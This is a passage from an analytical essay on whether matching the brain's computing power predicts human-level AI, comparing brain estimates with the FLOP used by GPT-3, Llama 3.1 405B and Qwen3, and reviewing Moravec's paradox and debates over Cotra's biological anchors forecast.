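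The numbers fit this explanation reasonably well. In ten years, a brain running at 10^14 operations per second performs about 3 × 10^22 operations, or 1.8 × 10^14 for every token the child hears. Training GPT-3 took about 10^12 FLOP per token, about 170 times less. If we count only a tenth of the brain's operations, to allow for everything else a child does, the brain still uses 17 times as many per token. The difference is larger with the higher estimates for the brain.

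Size can't be the whole explanation. Training an ordinary dense model with 100 trillion parameters on as many tokens per parameter as GPT-3 would take about 10^29 FLOP, which is 10,000 times the top of Erdil's range for a human lifetime. He infers that the brain is a very sparse network, using only a small part of itself at any moment, and suspects that it is also selective about what it puts effort into learning.

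## Whether the result supports or undermines hardware parity

The hardware-parity approach combines four claims, which can be true or false separately:

- A computer that performs as many operations per second as the brain has enough power to do what the brain does, given the right software.
- A computer that performs far fewer does not.
- The software follows soon after the hardware.
- A forecaster can therefore read the date of human-level AI from the price of computing.

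A forecast needs all four claims. Human-level AI can arrive well before the hardware matches the brain if a small fraction of the brain's operations is enough, and it will arrive well after if the software takes another fifty years. Language models provide some evidence on each claim, but only for language, and human-level AI would also have to see, move and learn as it works.

### Whether brain-level computing is enough

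A computer that performs 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP/s is almost certainly more than fast enough for language, given the right software. Llama 3.1 405B passed as human in typed conversations, and at speaking pace it performs 2.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about a quarter of the lowest common estimate for the brain. But the condition "given the right software" makes the claim hard to refute, because when a fast computer can't do something, a supporter can always blame the program.

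In about 2023, a contributor to an online forum argued that GPT-3 fits the approach well. The contributor assumed that GPT-3 uses 10^12 FLOP per token, that a person writes one token per second, and that the brain performs 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s. On these figures, GPT-3 writing at a person's pace uses 100 to 1,000 times less computing than the brain. The per-token figure is almost three times too high, but people speak about three times as fast as the assumed writing pace, so the gap is about the same for speech.

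The contributor didn't think this was a coincidence. GPT-3 was notable because it had begun to show human-like abilities, and it would be natural for those to appear at roughly human levels of computing. In 2017 the contributor had thought such a pattern about 50 percent likely, and was considerably more confident by the time of the post. The contributor considered biological comparisons a pretty good guide to progress in machine learning, but the timing they give is accurate only to within about ten years, so they become less useful as an event gets closer.

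Three orders of magnitude is a large gap, roughly the difference in weight between a chicken and an elephant. How impressive the match is depends on how wide a range of results seemed possible beforehand. Suppose someone in 2000 thought that fluent language could require anything from 10^6 to 10^26 FLOP/s, with every order of magnitude equally likely. GPT-3 would then have had a 30 percent chance of falling within three orders of magnitude of 10^15 FLOP/s by luck.

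The hardware of the time also limited the possible results. Whoever built the first fluent model in 2020 had to use that year's computers, which were already in the range of the brain estimates, and a company that wants the best model tends to make it as large as it can afford. A successful model from that year would therefore probably have used an amount of computing not too far from the brain figures, whatever the brain actually does.

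The smaller models that OpenAI trained alongside GPT-3 are better evidence that computing power mattered. They had the same basic design, but readers recognised the smallest one's news articles as machine-written far more often than the full model's. This supports Moravec's view that computing power sets the pace of AI. He pointed out in 1998 that the power available to a single AI program had risen from 1 MIPS to 500 in eight years, and that in the same period a program had proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

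Moravec also allowed that a brain may apply only part of its power to a task, and thought one thirtieth was plausible for Kasparov at chess. At speaking pace, Llama 3.1 405B runs at 1/37 of Moravec's estimate for the whole brain, almost the same rate as Deep Blue. That fraction is close to the language network's share of the brain's grey matter, which was measured independently and is about 1/28. But the match depends on using Moravec's estimate. If the brain performs 10^16 operations per second, the same share of it would perform 130 times as many operations as Llama.

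### Whether far less would do

Language counts against the claim that a computer needs something close to the brain's power. GPT-3 already ran at a ninth of the lowest common estimate at speaking pace, and later models need much less. In Epoch AI's comparison of models that fit on a gaming card, people's votes gave Qwen3 30B-A3B a higher rating than GPT-4o. As its name indicates, it has about 3 billion active parameters, so at speaking pace it performs

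2 × 3 × 10^9 × 3.3 ≈ 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s.

That is 1/500 of the lowest whole-brain estimate. Hidden reasoning could multiply the figure by about twenty, but it would still be far below 10^13. The votes don't show that the model would pass as a person, but it would be hard to deny that its English is fluent.

One reason to expect lower computing requirements is that doing a job can take far fewer operations than copying the mechanism that does it, as in Byrnes's Super Nintendo example.

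Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, gives another reason in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a critique of Moravec and later forecasters. He is confident that a mind as capable as a person's could run on fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs. Most neurons can fire no more than about 200 times a second. By a common rule in neuroscience, the brain has time for at most 100 steps in a row when it recognises something, while a computer can perform a billion each second.

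Long sequences of steps can save a lot of work. To find a word in a sorted list of a million, a computer can look at the middle entry, discard the half that can't contain the word, and repeat, finishing in about 20 steps. A machine that has time for only one or two steps has to compare the word with all million entries at once. A fast computer can imitate this slow parallel machine by making the comparisons one after another, but the slow machine doesn't have time to do the 20-step search.

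Language models hardly use this advantage. GPT-3 does a few hundred multiplications in sequence for each token, not far from the brain's hundred steps, and a dense model uses every parameter for every token. Yudkowsky's argument therefore doesn't explain why language models have needed so little computing so far. If he is right, there should be savings that developers have not yet found.

Moravec's figure already includes some savings, because it is based on efficient programs rather than simulated neurons. So the difference between copying the brain and performing its tasks is a stronger objection to estimates that count every synapse event than to his.

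A supporter of hardware parity can also reply that a forecaster needs to know how much computing the first success will take, rather than how much later, more efficient ones will. GPT-3 came five years before Qwen3 30B-A3B and used about 60 times as many operations at speaking pace. Developers generally get an ability to work before they make it efficient, as the decline in computing needed for the same ability shows. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the claim to one about how much computing people need while they still know little about the problem, and the brain is an indirect guide to that.

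The other possible reply is that language is only part of what a brain does. The whole brain could perform 10^14 useful operations per second, with language using a small share and sight and movement using the rest. This is consistent with everything known about language models, but it also means that their success provides little evidence about the brain's total.

### Moravec's order of difficulty

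Moravec described human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic and rote memorisation were in the lowlands, already under water by 1998, and chess and theorem proving were in the foothills. Locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were among the high peaks, which he expected the water to cover within another half century. He thought machines would "interact as intelligently as any human on any subject" only after that.

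Typed conversation arrived earlier than this picture suggests. Llama 3.1 405B can hold a conversation with about as many operations per second as Deep Blue needed for chess, which Moravec ranked as easier than social interaction. Computers have mastered only part of social interaction, which also involves faces, voices and timing, and spoken systems still do much worse than people at seeming human. But Moravec grouped social interaction with locomotion among the hardest abilities for computers, and programs learned to chat fluently well before robots could do ordinary housework.

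Moravec is better known for a related observation, called Moravec's paradox, that it is easy to make computers do things people find hard, such as playing checkers at an adult level, but hard to make them do things a one-year-old can do, such as seeing and moving. He attributed this to evolution, since animals have had a billion years to perfect sensing and movement, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old.

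Erdil uses a version of this explanation for why AI acquired language early. He thinks an ability is hard for AI when it is both old enough and valuable enough for evolution to have refined it heavily. Basic communication is old, but being good at it brings little advantage when the rest of the species is bad at it, so he thinks there was little evolutionary pressure to improve it until human culture began to develop quickly. Developers also have far more language data than any person receives. He therefore finds it unsurprising that fluent chatbots came before autonomous robots.

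Erdil suggests that people should differ little in abilities that evolution has refined for a long time, so the variation between people can help show which abilities those are. People differ little in muscle control, but much more in chess or mathematical research. Erdil thinks this pattern is why people wrongly suppose that chess is harder than language, and language harder than controlling muscles.

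The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He says nobody has tested it, and that it reflects which problems AI researchers find interesting. They pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving out both groups makes it look as though whatever is easy for people is hard for computers.

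This objection is less damaging to Erdil's version, which depends on how old an ability is and what data is available, rather than on a general rule that difficulty is reversed between humans and machines. Narayanan's doubts about the evolutionary explanation apply to both versions. He thinks reasoning may not be a separate, recent skill, since it builds on what animal brains have learned over hundreds of millions of years. The same could be true of language.

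Computer vision is a problem for Erdil's account too. Sight is ancient and very valuable, so it should have been among the last abilities computers acquired. But Narayanan points out that programs became dramatically better at recognising objects around 2012, eight years before GPT-3. Erdil could answer that recognising objects is a small part of seeing, or that developers had large collections of labelled pictures. But if plentiful data can outweigh a billion years of evolution, data alone may explain why language arrived early. There are hundreds of billions of words to learn from and no comparable record of the signals that move people's hands. Nobody has separated the evolutionary explanation from the one based on data, and a handful of abilities is too few to do so.

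Narayanan's example supports Moravec in another way, because it is a case of hardware holding back software. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind modern neural networks by the 1980s. According to Narayanan, the breakthrough in vision took so long because it needed graphics chips, which AI researchers had only recently begun to use.

If Erdil is right about evolution, a single figure for the brain is less useful than the hardware-parity approach assumes. An operation in a heavily refined part of the brain would accomplish more than one in a newer part, so the computing needed to match a given volume of tissue would vary by ability. Moravec took his conversion from the retina, which is old and highly refined, so applying it to language areas would overestimate the computing that language needs, as it seems to have done. This reasoning gives no grounds to expect that movement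 also needs less computing than the conversion implies.

### How soon software follows hardware

The length of the delay depends on which machine counts as the hardware. The table compares the year when a given amount of computing became available with the release years of GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the model of known size that later passed as human.

| Hardware | Available | GPT-3 (2020) | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) |
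|---|---|---|---|
| Largest supercomputers, a few times 10^12 operations per second | 1998 | 22 years later | 26 years later |
| 10^13 for about $1,000 | 2017 | 3 years later | 7 years later |
| 10^14 for about $1,000 | 2022 | 2 years earlier | 2 years later |
| 10^16 for about $1,000 | not yet | earlier | earlier |

With Moravec's later figure of 10^14, the software arrived at almost exactly the same time as the hardware. The timing seems to support his prediction, although GPT-3 needed something like eight data-centre chips rather than a $1,000 computer. Moravec had assumed that each machine would do one person's work, but companies shared large machines among many users.

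Moravec put the largest supercomputers of 1998 at a few million MIPS, with up to a trillion bytes of memory. GPT-3 needs 1.2 million MIPS and 350 billion bytes to produce text at speaking pace, if one instruction counts as one FLOP. One of those supercomputers could therefore have run GPT-3 about as fast as a person talks, provided its thousands of processors could have exchanged their results quickly enough.

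At 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, that supercomputer would have taken about 3,300 years to perform the 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3. Training it in a hundred days takes 3.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is 12,000 times that supercomputer's speed. Moravec thought computer power was then doubling every year. At that rate, the largest machines would have been fast enough in about 2012.

The computing needed for training is therefore a much better guide to when fluent language could arrive than the computing needed to run the finished model. Moravec based his date on the price of a machine that could run the finished model. Using training instead also shortens the delay between sufficient hardware and fluent language from 22 years to about eight, which leaves less of a gap to attribute to software. In 2012, nobody had yet invented the transformer, the design that GPT-3 uses.

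Other abilities have lagged much further behind their hardware. Yudkowsky argues that if brain-level computing made the remaining work easy, supercomputers should already match the agility and vision of spiders. By Moravec's conversion, 100 MIPS is enough to match a housefly, and AI programs were running on more than that by 1998. A supporter of hardware parity could reply that there is little money in imitating a spider, and that doing so would take a spider's body as well as its brain. Both points are true, but they make the delay depend on what people choose to work on, which a hardware chart can't show.

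### Cotra's model and Yudkowsky's objections

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the brain figure to estimate the computing needed to train an AI rather than to run one. She started with a neural network about as powerful as the brain and estimated how many examples it would take to train. The number depends partly on how far ahead the network has to plan, which she varied from seconds to years. Each set of assumptions gives a total in FLOP. She based another total on all the computing that animal brains performed over evolution. Cotra weighted the totals by how plausible she found them, then estimated the year when developers could afford enough computing, given cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms.

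She estimated a 10 percent chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's blog post *Biological Anchors* (2022). Alexander notes that Yudkowsky expected AI sooner and had once offered even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

Yudkowsky thought that Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake with a different number. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on three things. Forecasters can plot the first, the computing available over time, on a graph. They can't plot the second, the growth of knowledge about how to build AI, and they know almost nothing about the third, how much computing AI would need at a given level of knowledge. In his view, people study the brain's operations because these are easier to examine, even though they don't reveal when human-level AI will arrive.

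Yudkowsky also asks why the forecasters compare operations and not energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy so differently that the comparison is useless for forecasting. He argues that they use operations just as differently, and that people miss this only because they know less about operations than about energy.

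The comparison with energy goes too far, because giving a language model more electricity doesn't make it write better, but giving it more operations does, as the GPT-3 family shows. Operations are therefore at least the right kind of quantity to compare. Yudkowsky's objection still applies to the assumption that one operation in a computer should accomplish as much as one in a brain, since nothing in the evidence shows this.

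He mentioned mixture of experts as an example of how a new technique could change the amount of computing needed, although he doubted that it would lead anywhere. Most large open models now use it, and it has cut their operations per token severalfold. A forecaster could not have predicted when this would happen by studying the brain's operations.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra's work in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He distinguishes between bounding the date AI arrives and pinpointing it, and objects to Yudkowsky's suggestion that the model assumes AI must come from current methods. He argues that if training a brain-sized network by known methods would become affordable by some year, AI is likely to arrive by then, and a better method would only bring the date forward. This is a good defence of using brain comparisons to estimate the latest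 plausible date, but it means abandoning the attempt to predict the actual date from hardware prices.

Six years later, Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He credits Cotra with foreseeing that progress would come from more and more computing, but he thinks her date was about twenty years too late. The main error was in her estimate of how fast algorithms would improve. She had relied mostly on one study of image recognition, in which the computing needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months, and had assumed slower progress for harder tasks. She had acknowledged that she had studied this part of the model least.

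According to an analysis by John Crox, which Alexander cites, Cotra's model and a later version of it assumed that effective computing, meaning computing adjusted for better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold per year. Epoch AI measured 10.7-fold growth per year, from a 3.6-fold increase in computing and a threefold improvement in algorithms. Using the measured rates in the later version moves its date for human-level AI from 2043 to 2030.

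Alexander describes the gap as about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth per year, or about 12 years at 10.7-fold. If the brain estimate is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the date shifts by about five and a half years at the slower rate, or three at the faster one. The forecast was therefore more sensitive to the pace of research than to the brain estimate.

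A chart of hardware prices leaves out most of the growth in effective computing. On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms account for 46 percent of that growth, almost as much as the increase in the amount of computing used. That increase includes larger budgets and longer training runs as well as cheaper chips.

Yudkowsky expected a new way of building AI to make the calculations obsolete, and Alexander thinks that hasn't happened. But Alexander considers Yudkowsky basically right that the date would be earlier than Cotra's. Yudkowsky had argued that either current methods would succeed quickly or people would find better ones, and Alexander thinks current methods succeeded first.

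Kurzweil's date for the Turing test could prove right even though his hardware forecast was wrong. Models have already passed short versions of the test, while $1,000 still doesn't buy the computing he expected by about 2020. If a model passes a more demanding version by 2029, the year he predicted, he will have been right about the date even though the hardware was late and software advanced before it arrived.

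### What would have counted against parity

The approach has so much freedom that almost any language model could seem to match the brain. The whole-brain figure can be anywhere from 10^13 to 10^16. The share of the brain can be anything from 1 percent to all of it, and the rate can be anything from speaking pace to the 6,700 tokens per second at which models read a prompt. Dividing the brain's operations per second by the token rate gives the FLOP per token at which a model would exactly match the brain:

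- lowest: 1 percent of 10^13, at 6,700 tokens per second = 1.5 × 10^7 FLOP per token
- highest: all of 10^16, at 3.3 tokens per second = 3 × 10^15 FLOP per token

For dense models, these figures correspond to about 7.5 million and 1.5 quadrillion parameters. The smaller is a seventeenth the size of the smallest model that OpenAI trained alongside GPT-3, and the larger is more than 8,000 times the size of GPT-3. If fluent language had first appeared at any size between these two, somebody could have found a combination of choices that made the result look like parity. Yudkowsky similarly complains that wide forecasts are more likely to contain the right answer by coincidence.

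The test is much stricter if the token rate and the portion of the brain to count are chosen in advance. Speaking pace is the natural rate for comparing one speaker with another, and Moravec's forecast concerned the whole brain. If his figure of 10^14 is right to within a factor of ten either way, parity lies between 3 × 10^12 and 3 × 10^14 FLOP per token. GPT-3 is below that range by a factor of nine, and Llama 3.1 405B by a factor of almost four. Parity was therefore too high as a prediction of how much computing fluent language would need. Counting only the language network's 3.5 percent share lowers the range enough to include both models, but researchers measured that share long after Moravec made his forecast.

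Some results would have counted against hardware parity whatever choices were made in the comparison. For example, if a 1990 desktop computer, at about 1 MIPS, could have held a fluent conversation with the right program, computing power would not have been what held AI back. The history so far doesn't completely rule this out, since the computing needed to reach a given standard keeps falling. But even Qwen3 30B-A3B needs about 20,000 times as much computing power as that desktop had to run at speaking pace, and its training took far more computing.

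The result would also have counted against hardware parity if, by 2026, companies had spent years running models at 10^17 FLOP/s for each conversation, with training to match, and readers could still easily tell the output from human writing. Software would then have been far behind hardware, and the claim that it follows soon after would have been wrong for language. Instead, larger models have written better, which is the most direct support that language gives to the approach.

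Movement could provide a cleaner test than language, because forecasters can still commit to their choices before they know the answer. Moravec's figure implies that 10^14 operations per second is enough for a robot to do housework as well as a person, and $1,000 has bought that much computing since about 2022. If well-funded developers still can't build a robot that does this after many more years with far more computing, the software will not have followed soon after the hardware. If a robot can do it with 10^11 operations per second, Moravec's figure will have been much too high for movement as well as for language.
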